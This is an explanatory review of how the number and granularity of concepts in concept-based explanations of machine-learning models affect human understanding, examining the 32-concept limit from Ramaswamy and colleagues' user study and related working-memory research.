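# How the number and granularity of concepts affect human understanding of explanations

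## What concept-based explanations contain and how their size is counted

A concept-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of concepts. A concept is a named property that a person can in principle judge present or absent in an input, such as "sofa" in a photo or "time pressure" in an email. Most models that classify images or text turn their input into long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, which are of little use to someone asking why a photo was classified as "bedroom". A concept-based explanation replaces these numbers with concepts such as "bed", "sofa" and "television", usually with a weight beside each.

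Such a list is useful only if the reader can recognise each concept in the input, combine the concepts according to their weights, and then form a judgement about the model. A reader can fail at any one of these steps even after doing the others well.

Researchers obtain concept-based explanations in two ways. One way starts from a finished model. Researchers run it on images in which people have already labelled the concepts (a "probe" dataset), then fit a simple formula that approximates the model's outputs from the labels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for a model that sorts photos into types of scene. The formula explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts, from bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5) down to spotlight and flower (−0.1 each). Sky has a weight of +1.3 because the weights reflect what occurs together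 in the labelled photos, which may not match people's idea of a bedroom. Since the formula is an approximation, it can also disagree with the model.

The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts *g*(*x*) from the input *x*, and then predicts the label *f*(*g*(*x*)) from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of the paper's models graded knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

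Because the prediction depends on the input only through the concept values, a user can change a value and see how the prediction changes. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that entry and get a new grade. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with sparrows in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* The model fails to detect a striped chest and names the wrong species, but it names the right one once the user switches "striped chest" on.

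### The weighted sum

In most of these explanations each class has a score, and the score is the sum of the weights of the concepts present, plus a constant:

score = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *c* is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, *w* is the weight of that concept for the class, and *b* is the constant, which balances the classes against one another. The explanation selects the class with the highest score.

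Ramaswamy and colleagues used the scene "golf course" to teach this arithmetic to their study participants. The table applies their weights to two photos from the instructions and includes a case in which a reader overlooks the sky in the golf course photo.

| Concept | Weight | Photo with grass and sky | Same photo, sky overlooked | Photo with building, sky, person and road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
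| Grass | +2.61 | +2.61 | +2.61 | 0 |
| Building | −1.94 | 0 | 0 | −1.94 |
| Sky | +1.85 | +1.85 | 0 | +1.85 |
| Wall | −1.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | +1.03 | 0 | 0 | +1.03 |
| Road | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Constant | +3.71 | +3.71 | +3.71 | +3.71 |
| **Score for "golf course"** | | **8.17** | **6.32** | **3.78** |

A score is meaningful mainly in comparison with the scores of other classes. The last photo gets 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so "street" ranks higher. An oversight therefore matters when it changes which class scores highest. Overlooking the sky lowers the "golf course" score by 1.85 points and also changes the score of every other class in which sky has a weight.

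The reader has to check for concepts with negative weights even when they are absent. The golf course photo contains no building, wall or road, but the reader has to look for all three before arriving at 8.17.

The weighted sum is common but not universal. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which is a weighted sum, for the birds. For the X-rays they used a small neural network, in which the effect of one concept can depend on the others, so no fixed list of weights fully describes how the concepts affect the prediction. Some models also replace the yes-or-no values with graded ones. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a concept's contribution is its weight multiplied by its strength relative to the average training image. A concept weaker than average has a negative strength, so it raises a class's score if its weight is also negative.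 The paper's charts label these weaker-than-average concepts "NOT". The model classifies one bird as a red-headed woodpecker mainly because of "a red head", with some further support from the lack of "a rosy breast".

### Four ways to count concepts

The "number of concepts" in an explanation can refer to four different quantities, which may differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

Vocabulary size is the number of concepts that a method can draw on. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 1,197 for Network Dissection, which attaches concept names to individual neurons of an image model, and 660 for Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits a prediction into a weighted combination of concepts. The original bird-classifying bottleneck model has 112. Vocabularies grew when researchers turned to vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. These networks can estimate how well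 any phrase fits a picture, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. Panousis and Marcos (2026) observe in *Clarity* that models of this kind typically consider thousands of concepts. For ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 concepts drawn from candidates that a language model proposed. SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, has a vocabulary of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases.

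A separate count is the number of concepts with non-zero weight for a given class, which is usually only part of the vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues trained the last layer of their model with a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero, and set its strength so that each class kept 25 to 35 concepts. For ImageNet, this left 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million. The original bottleneck models lacked a sparse final layer, so all 112 bird attributes can enter the score of every species.

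The number of concepts active for one input is a separate count, because a concept may have a weight for a class but be missing from a particular photo. SpLiCE, which has no classes, rewrites the internal representation of an image in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. The example images that Bhalla and colleagues print each use between 7 and 20 of the 15,000 concepts.

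How many concepts an input needs also depends on how hard it is to classify. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents bottleneck models that take in concepts one at a time and can stop once the prediction is confident enough. Confidence passed 90% after two concepts for a photo of a gorilla and after three for a photo of a boxer dog. A photo of a polar bear needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

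Explanation length is the number of concepts a person sees in one explanation, and it depends partly on what the designers choose to display. Bhalla and colleagues print the top seven concepts for each image, however many are active. Oikarinen and colleagues plot only the largest contributions to a decision, and their diagrams of whole classes leave out weights of 0.05 or less in absolute value. Bogani and colleagues instead cut the vocabulary itself to six concepts and showed all six every time, in blue if the model had detected the concept and in grey if it had not. The six concepts in the email version were "problem alert", "time pressure", "attachment interaction", "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request".

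Explanation length is probably the best guide to a reader's effort on a single case. In the golf course example, two concepts are active, but the reader checks six. Shortening the display reduces that effort but hides contributions that still count toward the model's score.

Some well-known comparisons mix these quantities. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the hundreds or thousands of concepts in existing methods with the maximum of 32 they recommend for one explanation. The comparison is fair for the original bird model, because all 112 attributes can contribute to each score. It is much weaker for Network Dissection, where someone who looks up a neuron reads a label chosen from 1,197 candidates and does not have to consider them all.

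A large vocabulary still has drawbacks. Anyone inspecting the whole model rather than one decision has to deal with far more of the vocabulary. Stammer and colleagues point out that large vocabularies also contain duplicates and concepts split into near-identical parts, which make debugging and correction by hand harder.

### What the counts leave out

Two explanations of equal length can differ considerably in how much effort they require and how much information they give, depending on the granularity of their concepts. Granularity is how broad or specific a concept is, from coarse ("bird") to fine ("striped chest"). Finer concepts cannot always be put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues note, for example, that telling two species of snake apart may depend on patterns that are hard to describe.

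Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the concepts in an explanation account for. An explanation of a "bedroom" prediction that mentions only the bed is easy to read, but it doesn't show why a coffee table counts against that prediction.

Machine learnability is how well a simple classifier can learn to detect a concept from a model's features. If the classifier does badly, there is reason to doubt that the model relies on that concept. Human learnability is how well people can apply a concept to new cases after seeing a few examples. A concept may be high in one kind of learnability and low in the other.

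### What experiments measure

Experiments with human readers report several outcomes, and a good deal of apparent disagreement between them comes from treating these as one thing.

- **Recognition recall** is the share of concepts present in an input that a person correctly marks as present.
- **Simulation accuracy** is how often a person correctly predicts the model's output.
- **Decision accuracy** is how often a person's own answer to the task is right, whatever the model predicted.
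- **Time** is usually the number of seconds spent on each case.
- **Stated preference** is which explanation people say they would rather have. Many experiments also ask how far people trust the model or how confident they are in their own answers.

Recall and simulation accuracy can differ even in the golf course example. The reader who overlooks the sky finds one of the two concepts present, a recall of 50%, but still correctly predicts "golf course" as long as every other scene scores lower on the same selections. A reader who ticks all six boxes has a recall of 100%, because wrongly marking concepts as present does not lower recall, but gets a score of 4.64 instead of 8.17. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar difference in their human study, where recall fell as the list of concepts grew but simulation accuracy hardly changed.

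The time people take is hard to interpret without the other measures. A longer list takes more time because it contains more to judge, and extra time on a list of fixed length could mean that people are either confused or being careful.

Simulation accuracy can differ from decision accuracy because someone who predicts a faulty model perfectly, and then adopts its answers, will make all of its mistakes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested how far the two kinds of task agree. Participants saw 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of each plate's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, with 183 people in the final analysis, participants knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In another, 102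 people had to answer the question themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which is similar to a list of concepts.

People who had to predict the AI did equally well with both explanations (64% correct), and 62% of them preferred the similar plates. Among those who made their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient list. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient list, against 63% with the similar plates. A simulation test alone would have shown no difference in performance, and a preference survey of the people making decisions would have favored the explanation with which they did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI forces people to study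 the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can skip it and accept the recommendation. They did not test this account directly, though both main results held when they repeated the studies.

Confidence and trust are also unreliable substitutes for accuracy. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, participants who saw the model's label and its six concepts classified 83% of emails correctly, compared with 76% for participants without any help, but the groups did not differ significantly in confidence. Most of the gain came from the label, which alone brought accuracy to 81%. Panousis and Marcos asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts alone whether a model had classified an image correctly. Trust in a model rose only moderately with its share of inactive concepts and tended to be lower for the more accurate models. It was much more closely related to whether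 the concepts shown were true of the image.

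## The experiment behind the limit of 32 concepts

The advice to keep explanations to 32 concepts or fewer comes from a study with 125 people, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in full at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. Their paper also examines the choice of probe dataset and how easily machines can learn the concepts.

The researchers measured how well people worked with explanations of different lengths, then asked which length people would prefer. The measurements give fairly good evidence that people recognise a smaller share of the concepts when the list is longer, but they don't show a limit at 32. That number comes mainly from the stated preferences.

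### The task

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All were in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98%. Their experience with machine learning averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics.

Each person saw only one type of explanation. Twenty-five people saw explanations with 8 concepts, 25 saw explanations with 16, and 50 saw explanations with 32. Another 25 saw no concepts and instead got, for each scene, ten example photos for which the model had predicted that scene.

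For each photo, participants chose which of four scenes they thought the model had predicted, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The screen identified the scenes only by letters, such as "Scene A". People in the concept groups had a checklist and ticked each concept they could see in the photo. The screen also showed each scene's score, a weighted sum that changed with every tick.

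The lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts all came from the same fitting procedure, which penalises large weights. A stronger penalty leaves fewer concepts. Each list's length is the total number of concepts used across the scenes, so the formula for a single scene may use only some of them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues put together five sets of ten photos. Half the photos in each set showed shops, markets, commercial buildings, cities or towns, and half showed homes or hotels. In most participant groups, five people worked through each set. In the 32-concept group, each person saw only five photos because the full ten made the study "too long and overwhelming". That group had twice as many people, so every group produced 250 answers about the same photos.

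A practice example in the instructions shows how much overlooking one concept can matter. The photo contains a wall, a floor and a person, but the screen shows the scores that result from ticking only the wall and the person. The last column of the table adds the floor.

| Scene | Weight of "floor" | Score with wall and person ticked | Score with floor ticked as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.63 | 4.81 | **6.44** |
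| 2 | none | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 3 | −2.24 | **6.46** | 4.22 |
| 4 | −1.66 | −0.43 | −2.09 |

Someone who doesn't tick the floor has ticked two of the three concepts that are present, a recall of 67%, and gets scene 3 as the answer. Ticking all three gives scene 1.

### Recall, time and accuracy

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
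| Photos per person | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Recognition recall | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Time divided by number of concepts | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | – |
| Simulation accuracy | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Recall fell by about 15 points between the shortest and the longest list, while simulation accuracy stayed within two points. People spent longer on the longer lists, but the time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4.

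People may well have spent the same time on each concept in all three groups, so the times don't really suggest that those with 32 concepts rushed. Participants also had to look at the photo, read the scores and choose a scene, however long the list was. If that took a fixed 8 seconds per photo and each concept added 1.2 seconds, the totals for 8, 16 and 32 concepts would be 17.6, 27.2 and 46.4 seconds, which almost exactly match the observed times.

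Recall may also have fallen because the longer lists contained harder concepts. The 32-concept checklist that Ramaswamy and colleagues print includes "wall", "sky" and "road", but also "ashcan", "bucket", "pedestal" and "trade name". A bucket is easier to overlook than a wall. Average recall over the whole list can't separate the effect of a longer list from that of a harder one. That would require comparing recall for the same eight concepts when they appear alone and when they appear among 24 others.

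Tiredness could also have contributed to the fall in recall. Over the whole session, each person made 80 judgements about concepts in the 8-concept group and 160 in the 16-concept group. The 32-concept group also made 160 each, because they saw fewer photos. Recall fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts, where the number of judgements doubled, but by only 4.2 points between 16 and 32, where it stayed the same. This pattern would fit an effect of tiredness, though the differences are too uncertain to say much more.

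How uncertain they are can be estimated roughly from the standard deviations in the paper, assuming that these describe the spread across participants. Dividing a standard deviation by the square root of the group size gives the standard error, which is the typical error of an average from a group of that size. For recall:

- 8 concepts: 27.7 / √25 ≈ 5.5 points
- 32 concepts: 24.9 / √50 ≈ 3.5 points
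- difference between the two groups: √(5.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 6.6 points

The gap of 14.9 points is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly 2% of the time. The gap in simulation accuracy is 1.2 points with a standard error of 5.7, a ratio of about 0.2. If the deviations instead describe the spread across 50 photos, the ratios become 2.8 and 0.3, which support much the same conclusion.

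Recall probably does fall between 8 and 32 concepts, although neither the change from 8 to 16 nor the change from 16 to 32 is clear on its own. Accuracy appeared to hold steady, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change. The data are compatible with accuracy being anywhere from 10 points higher with 32 concepts to 12 points higher with 8.

For the concept groups, the paper counts an answer as correct if the scene with the highest score, given what the person ticked, matches the model's prediction. The person's own final choice doesn't affect the figure, even if they distrusted the scores and picked another scene. The group with example photos had no scores, so its 60.0% must come from people's actual choices.

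Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer "little to no advantage" over examples, since scores were 64.8% with 8 concepts and 60.0% with examples, which took less time. The gap is only about 0.6 standard errors, so the study does not establish an advantage for concepts. But the answers for concepts were computed from the concepts people ticked, while people chose the answers for examples themselves, and it is hard to know whether this difference favors concepts or examples.

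### Why accuracy can hold while recall falls

The study may have been too small to detect a real drop in accuracy with longer lists. But there are also good reasons why the two measures could give different results.

Recall counts every concept equally, but the score depends on the concepts' weights. In the 32-concept example, the weights for scene D range from −2.73 for "skyscraper" to +0.07 for "mountain", with "grass" at −1.88. Ignoring signs, the eight smallest weights add up to about 2.1. Someone who overlooked all eight of those concepts would change scene D's score by less than someone who overlooked only the skyscraper, so they could have very poor recall and still answer correctly.

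The same example shows that a few ticks can be enough to separate two scenes. Ticking only "sky" and "skyscraper" out of 32 concepts gives scene C a score of 5.71 and scene D a score of −2.73 + 0.40 + 0.63 = −1.70. With a lead of more than seven points, scene C can still win despite many oversights. In the practice example, by contrast, the floor has a large positive weight for one leading scene and a large negative weight for the other, so missing it reverses the result.

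The way the lists were made probably strengthens this effect. As the penalty weakens, the concepts added to the formula late tend to be those that improve the fit least. A longer list would then contain many concepts that lower recall when people miss them but seldom determine which scene wins.

A longer list also offers more clues in total. Suppose a photo contains 4 of the concepts on the short list and 10 of those on the long one (these two numbers are invented). At the recall rates in the study, a person would find about 3 concepts and miss 1 with the short list, and find about 6 and miss 4 with the long one.

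People got about 36% of the answers wrong at every list length, although ticking the concepts perfectly would have given the right answer every time. The wrong answers probably came from overlooking or wrongly ticking a few concepts with large weights. If so, a designer might gain more by making sure that people can recognise those concepts than by removing minor ones from the end of the list.

### The choice between simplicity and correctness

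In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. They saw the explanation for the scene "embassy" at different lengths and a bar chart of "correctness", a measure of completeness. Correctness is the percentage of the model's predictions for which the explanation gives the predicted scene the highest score. The chart showed that explanations with more concepts matched the model better overall.

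| Maximum number of concepts | Share of participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% (the remainder) |
| 8 | 28% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 32 | 21% |
| 64 | 6% |

The written comments suggest that people weighed the correctness of an explanation against its length. One participant wanted 32 concepts because they considered that option the most correct. Another chose 16 because longer explanations added comparatively little correctness. Others wanted as few concepts as possible.

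Ramaswamy and colleagues add up the three middle options and report that 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They recommend keeping explanations under 32. Very few participants wanted 64 concepts, but 73% chose 16 or fewer, so a limit of 16 would also have had the support of a large majority. The options doubled each time, so the study didn't test whether people would have accepted 40 or 50 concepts.

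The answers also depend on the bar chart, because people chose a compromise between length and correctness for one model and one set of explanations. More of them might have chosen 64 concepts if correctness had kept rising steeply up to that number, and they would have had little reason to choose 32 if it had levelled off at 8. The preferred length could therefore be quite different for a medical model that needs many findings to reproduce its diagnoses, or for a simple model that needs three.

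The limit could also differ between people. The paper acknowledges that developers looking for faults in a model may accept longer explanations than ordinary users would, for the sake of correctness. Its authors expect the results of the first part to depend much less on expertise, because participants only have to find objects in photos. This seems reasonable for walls and buckets, but less so for X-rays or bird plumage.

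### How far the study supports a limit

In the paper's abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper bound beyond which explanations are "much less practically useful". No group in the first part worked with more than 32 concepts, so the study did not measure usefulness beyond that point. Their conference slides are more careful, stating only that participants prefer explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

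The first part doesn't single out 32 within its range, either. Recall was best and time shortest with 8 concepts, and accuracy was about the same at all three lengths. Taken alone, these results would favour 8 over 32, at least for photos that 8 concepts can explain. They wouldn't show whether 4 is even better, since nobody did the task with 4.

The decision to halve the number of photos for the 32-concept group is informal evidence that 32 concepts are a lot. At the median pace, ten photos would have taken that group nearly eight minutes, compared with about three minutes for the 8-concept group. But halving the photos also makes the groups harder to compare, because it may have limited the effect of tiredness on the 32-concept group's recall and accuracy.

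The choice of photos is a more serious problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, agreed with the model. This was a reasonable way to isolate how people cope with longer explanations. But the groups saw the same photos, so 8 concepts had to be enough to identify the model's prediction in every one. The extra concepts on the longer lists could add work, but the study included no photos where they could correct an error made with the short list.

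Outside the experiment, short explanations fail to reproduce the model's prediction for some photos. Suppose that 8 concepts reproduce it for 70% of photos and 32 concepts for 85% (again, invented figures). If readers made as many mistakes as in the study, and if we ignore mistakes that happen to produce the right answer, they would correctly predict the model's output about 45% of the time with 8 concepts and 54% with 32. Readers would therefore do better with the longer explanations, even though the experiment found no difference. The first part of the study thus measured the drawbacks of longer explanations but excluded their main benefit, which is that they reproduce the model's predictions for more photos.

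The task also differs from how people normally see such explanations. Participants had to check the photo for every concept on the list, including the many that were absent. In most real uses, the model or the explanation method has already filled in the concepts, and the reader looks them over. In Bogani and colleagues' email study, for example, the six concepts were already marked as detected or not. Reading 32 completed entries is presumably quicker than searching a photo for 32 objects. It may also be easier to do badly, because nothing forces the reader to check whether the entries are true.

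In another respect the experiment was easier than real use, because the software did all the arithmetic. A reader with a printed list of 32 weights would have to combine them without help, for several classes at once. The study tested how well people recognise concepts but not how well they combine the weights, where long lists might cause the most difficulty. It could therefore overstate or understate the difficulty of a long explanation, depending on whether the real explanation already marks which concepts are present and whether software adds up the weights.

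### Later uses of the figure

Some later papers cite the study for more than it found. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites it to support the claim that dozens of concepts are far more than people can process at any given time. But participants with 32 concepts did about as well at simulation as those with 8. They also worked through the concepts one by one, on a checklist that saved their answers, so the study provides little evidence about how many concepts a person can hold in mind at once.

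Barker and colleagues also collected 900 selections in which people chose the concepts they wanted to use for images of birds. People varied in how many concepts they selected, and they tended to favour concepts that were less informative for identifying the species. This variation in number fits the wide spread of answers in the earlier preference task, and it is a reason to let users adjust the number of concepts instead of fixing it for everybody.

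More than half of the participants in the earlier study chose 16 or 32 concepts, but Panousis and Marcos write that users preferred "a handful of concepts per explanation" and that this has driven the development of sparser concept bottleneck models. The study plausibly influenced that development, but it can't be the only reason for it, because the sparse methods they list include one from 2020, before the study appeared.

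The limit of 32 probably does not apply to every kind of explanation. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction, or whose removal changes it. For example, "harbour" alone can be enough to keep the prediction "ship". Every concept in such a set matters to the result, whereas many concepts on the checklist of 32 were absent from the photo and many had small weights. A set of 32 necessary concepts might therefore well be harder to understand than a checklist of the same length. Sets that large hardly arise in practice, because Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues found that sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did.

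No prominent replication of the 32-concept experiment appeared in 2025 or 2026. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Ramaswamy and colleagues spent only about $800 on the study and published the code for their interface. A replication that included a 64-concept group and photos for which the short explanations are wrong would address the two largest gaps.

*ConSim*, a 2025 paper on automated tests of concept-based explanations, replaces human participants with language models, which use concepts to try to predict another model's output. The tests varied the number of extracted concepts from 3 to 500. The best number was often very high, which the paper attributes to the tests displaying only the most important concepts. A method can therefore extract many concepts and still give a short explanation. The result doesn't show how many displayed concepts a person can use, since a language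 model doesn't get tired by a long list, as a person might.

The most similar later study with people is the trust experiment by Panousis and Marcos. Participants were given the concepts already filled in, along with their contributions to the prediction, which is the difference from the original experiment that matters most for everyday use. Each participant rated 30 images on a five-point scale, and the average rating measured trust in each model.

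The share of inactive concepts correlated moderately with trust (0.63), but the correlation was not statistically significant. Panousis and Marcos then controlled for Clarity, a score they devised that combines this share with the share of active concepts that are true of the image and the model's accuracy. With Clarity controlled for, the share of inactive concepts had almost no separate relation to trust. This evidence is limited because Clarity already includes that share, and the reported significance levels imply that the correlations rest on only eight models. It is more telling that Clarity predicted trust equally well (0.97) when they left the number of concepts out of the score.

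This suggests that people reading a completed list care less about its length than about whether the entries are true. Length could still do harm, since someone can trust a list of 50 concepts after reading only the first five.

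## Working memory and the cost of each new concept

Arguments for short explanations often start from working memory, the small store in which people keep information while they are using it. Psychologists call the demand that a task places on this store cognitive load. The classic studies report limits on working memory, mostly between four and seven items. These limits would apply directly to explanations if every concept on a list took up a place in working memory, but the tasks in those studies differ a good deal from reading a list that stays on the screen.

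### From seven items to four

The best-known number is seven, from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard single tones and could identify about six pitches without confusing them. People tasting salt water could identify about four levels of saltiness. Memory experiments gave similar numbers for a very different task. People could repeat back a list of about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or five one-syllable words just after hearing it.

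Miller suspected that the similarity between the limits on identifying tones and remembering lists was a coincidence. How well people identify a tone depends on how much information the judgement requires, whereas memory for a list depends on the number of chunks, which are familiar units such as words. Five short words contain about 15 speech sounds, but someone who knows the words has only five things to remember.

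People can remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people to replace groups of binary digits with ordinary numbers, such as 5 for 101. After five or ten minutes of study they could all repeat longer sequences, but they improved less than the researchers had expected. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller argued that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose part of the next group while still working out the last one.

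A concept such as "bed" also combines many details into one unit, and readers need no practice with it because they have used the word all their lives. A concept that an explanation has just defined is more like Smith's code after five minutes of study, because readers have had little practice using it.

Miller also describes listeners judging tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration. They could distinguish about 150 kinds of sound, but they judged each property less accurately than when it varied alone. Judging tones this way is more like ticking concepts in a photo than repeating a list is, and the loss of accuracy fits the fall in recall that Ramaswamy and colleagues found with longer checklists. The comparison is loose, though, because a photo stays in view and people can check it for one concept at a time.

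Later, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that people remember seven items by grouping them and silently repeating them. When an experiment prevents both, they remember only about four chunks, with averages between three and five. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are 12 items to most people but four chunks to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

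Cowan excludes tasks where people can still see the items while recalling them, because they can look again and refill their memory. A list of concepts on a screen also stays visible, so the limits of seven and four items don't apply to its length.

Showing each weight beside its concept's name on a screen also makes people much less likely to mix up the weights. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists of different lengths. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving one that was not on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which word belonged where. Someone recalling an explanation might likewise remember "sky", "grass" and both weights, but attach the weights to the wrong concepts.

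Memory limits still apply to whatever the screen does not show. Suppose a reader adds up the weights for four scenes without pen or paper. By the last scene, they are holding three finished scores and a running total, which is about as much as Cowan's limit allows. A reader who keeps only the best score so far has to remember just that score and the running total. The memory load depends on the number of scenes and the reader's method, and is the same for 8 concepts as for 32. The longer list mainly means more additions and more chances to make a mistake.

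### Concepts that depend on one another

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, looked for a limit that would hold even when people could see the information. They showed bar graphs of invented results to 30 academic staff and graduate students, all experienced with this kind of data, and asked them to choose the matching description. The results contained interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly when the cakes are carrot than when they are chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate would itself depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing.

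The researchers tried to keep the amount of material equal, for instance by comparing one four-way problem with two three-way problems. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. UQ News (2005), the University of Queensland's news service, reported that their confidence also fell, and warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and leave parts of it out.

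The graphs stayed beside the descriptions, so forgetting cannot be the main reason for the difficulty. However, the limit of four applies to variables that people have to consider together, and a weighted sum doesn't require that. A bed adds 4.2 to the "bedroom" score whether or not the photo also contains a coffee table, so a reader can add the bed's weight and then consider the next object.

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed to improve teaching, measures the complexity of a task by the number of elements that a person has to process at the same time because they interact. Learning the symbols for the chemical elements is a lot of work, but a student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3*x* = 9 involves far less material, yet researchers who use the theory count 15 interacting elements for a beginner, one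 for each symbol in the three lines of the solution. Someone who knows algebra handles all 15 symbols as one or two elements.

The theory gives no fixed limit for explanations either, because the count depends on what the reader already knows, which researchers can only estimate. But it does suggest that a longer weighted sum, like a longer list of chemical symbols, should take more time roughly in proportion to its length, without a point at which readers suddenly fail. The steady rise in time from 8 to 32 concepts in the photo study fits this.

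A short list of concepts can still be hard to understand if the concepts interact. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray model, the effect of a bone spur on the grade can depend on the other nine concepts. Ten concepts are few compared with the photo study's list, but nobody could work out a ten-way interaction by looking at it.

*Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) describes two ways people get round the limit: splitting a problem into steps, or merging several variables into one. A radiologist might hold eight findings fixed and vary the other two, or combine bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space into "joint damage". Merging makes the problem manageable but hides some of the relations, so the radiologist could no longer see how the spurs and the narrowing affect the grade separately.

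### The experiments with alien meals and medicines

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much time different kinds of complexity add. The explanations were sets of rules rather than weighted sums. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a machine-learning system might produce.

All the rules were about aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one domain, a supposed AI system had worked out which foods each alien liked in different situations, and in the other, which medicines suited each alien's symptoms. According to one rule, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, should get either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods in each category, such as grains and spices. Each question was about a new alien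 with its own rules.

Participants saw three observations about the alien, all of which they needed for the answer, and did three kinds of task:

- **Simulation:** choose a food or medicine that fits the rules.
- **Verification:** decide whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one of the observations were different.

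Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each domain. One varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10 lines) and the number of terms in the output of each rule (2 or 5). Another varied the number of "cognitive chunks", their term for newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5). The third varied how often the same input conditions appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times).

A chunk in these experiments is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the project that covers only verification, gives the example "checking the news or coughing". The explanation can define this combination as "windy" on a line of its own and then use that name in the rules, or it can write out the full combination wherever it applies.

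The researchers recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk for each experiment, 900 in total, and kept between 52 and 70 per experiment. They excluded people who did not get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts, and six who spent more than five minutes on a single question. The 367 who remained had already shown they could follow such rules, so the results may understate the trouble that complex rules would cause a less able or less patient reader.

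The table gives the estimated change in response time, based on correct answers only. It is unclear which figures are for meals and which are for medicines, because the two domain names are reversed between the paper's text and its tables.

| Change in the explanation | One domain | The other domain |
|---|---|---|
| One more chunk | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Chunks left unnamed instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
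| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Adding chunks and naming them each had a statistically significant effect in both domains. Extra lines and extra output terms had significant effects in only one domain after correction for the large number of tests, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine.

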